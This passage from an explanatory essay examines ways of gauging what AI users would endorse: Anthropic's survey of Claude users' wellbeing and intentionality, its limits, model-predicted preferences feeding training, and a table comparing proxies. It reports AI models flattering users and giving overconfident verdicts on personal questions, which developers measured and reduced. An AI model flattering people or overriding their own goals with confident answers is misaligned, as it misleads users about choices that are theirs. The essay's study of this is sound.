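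How people used AI was more closely related to their wellbeing. Anthropic measured "intentionality", meaning whether people used AI deliberately and felt in control of their use. People who scored higher reported better wellbeing on all four measures. 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the 47-page study, gives the strongest correlation as 0.36, with self-knowledge. This means that differences in intentionality account for about 13% (0.36 squared) of the differences in self-knowledge, and less for the other three measures.

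Intentionality is closer to endorsement than hours of use, since someone who keeps opening Claude out of habit may well wish they didn't. More than a third of the respondents said this sometimes happened to them. But the correlation doesn't show that deliberate use makes people better off. People whose lives are going well may find it easier to use anything deliberately, and people who generally feel in control will probably score high on both sets of questions. The score is also accurate only if people know how they use AI, and most participants in Cheng and colleagues' study didn't.

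Between March and September, the only measure that changed significantly was how capable people felt, which fell from 4.21 to 4.12. The fall was about three times as large among those aged 18 to 24. In interviews, 25% of that age group said one of their skills had declined, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over. However, 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026) reports that the fall wasn't related to how much people used Claude, and that those whose use grew felt slightly more capable. There was no comparison group, so we don't know whether young people who didn't use AI also felt less capable by September.

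Only 28% of the original respondents answered the second survey, and the first excluded anyone who had stopped using Claude before March. Averages can also hide a small group who are doing badly. In research on ChatGPT by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, emotional conversations were common only among a small share of heavy users, and the researchers warned that platform-wide averages might miss the effects on these users.

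Anthropic has an interest in the main result, because if the amount of use doesn't matter, the company has no reason to discourage it. The randomized experiment by Zhao and colleagues found evidence against that result on one measure, loneliness, which fell among people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks. In Anthropic's favor, it also published the fall in how capable people felt, even though that finding doesn't help sell its product.

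In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic concedes that the analyses labs publish often answer the labs' own questions. In a pilot, the company let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude use, though it still collected the data. Under the same arrangement, an outside group could ask Claude users which kinds of reliance they would rather give up, then check whether those users managed to give them up.

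### Letting the model predict

All these methods take up the user's time, and most conversations contain no rating, instruction or survey answer. When Hannah asks for her reviews, Claude has to predict what she would endorse from what she has typed and what it remembers about her.

Claude's predictions also enter its training. Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to write practice conversations and rank possible responses, and that the company can train future models on the results. This is much cheaper than asking people, and a model can apply the same standard to millions of examples. But if Claude wrongly predicts that most managers would be glad to hand over their staff reviews, it may rank responses accordingly, and the next model may learn the mistake before any manager has had a chance to object.

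Cheng and colleagues tried to get models to give fewer verdicts on personal questions, and found that asking them to reason about the user's long-term goals wasn't enough. The models may have concluded that the user needed a confident answer in the long term. The researchers then tried telling models the user's goal, such as working the matter out alone or getting a fast answer, and also had models choose from a short list of goals before replying. A short list at least lets the user see which goal the model picked and correct it.

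Developers can already measure some of the ways a prediction goes wrong. Anthropic studied the personal guidance people sought in about 639,000 conversations and used what it learned to create training data. Its model Opus 4.7 then flattered users half as often as Opus 4.6 when they asked about relationships. Less flattery is an improvement by almost any standard, but an honest assistant can still write a review that Hannah should have written herself. Anthropic says that how to define and measure good guidance is still an open question.

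Anthropic could use its dashboard to test Claude's predictions. Claude could predict which tasks Hannah and a thousand other consenting users will say they want to keep, before they see the dashboard. If Claude was usually wrong, Anthropic would know not to let it act on such guesses without asking. Even a good result would only show that Claude can predict what people say on one calm afternoon.

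### The proxies compared

In the table, the cost is what the method demands of users or developers.

| Proxy | Which self it consults | Main bias | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating on the spot | The present self, just after reading the answer | Favors flattery and confident promises | Almost none |
| Rating after a real outcome | The later self, including any change the AI caused | Misses outcomes that leave no trace, and mixes real change with noise | Weeks of waiting, and access to private data |
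| Rating after a simulated outcome | A simulated later self with fixed preferences | Can't detect that the AI changed what the person wants | Computing, and a realistic simulator |
| Standing instruction | The earlier self who wrote it | Goes out of date, and may not fit the case | A little of the user's time |
| Survey of ideal preferences | The present self, away from temptation | People may give the answer they think they should | Regular surveys, and some lost clicks |
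| Showing people their own use | The present self, looking back at earlier ones | Labels and mood affect the verdict | Access to the whole history |
| Wellbeing survey | The self on the day of the survey | Measures how life is going, which many other things affect | Months of follow-up, and a comparison group |
| The model's prediction | Nobody, unless someone checks it with the person | The model's own tendencies replace the person's | Little to make, but a lot to check |
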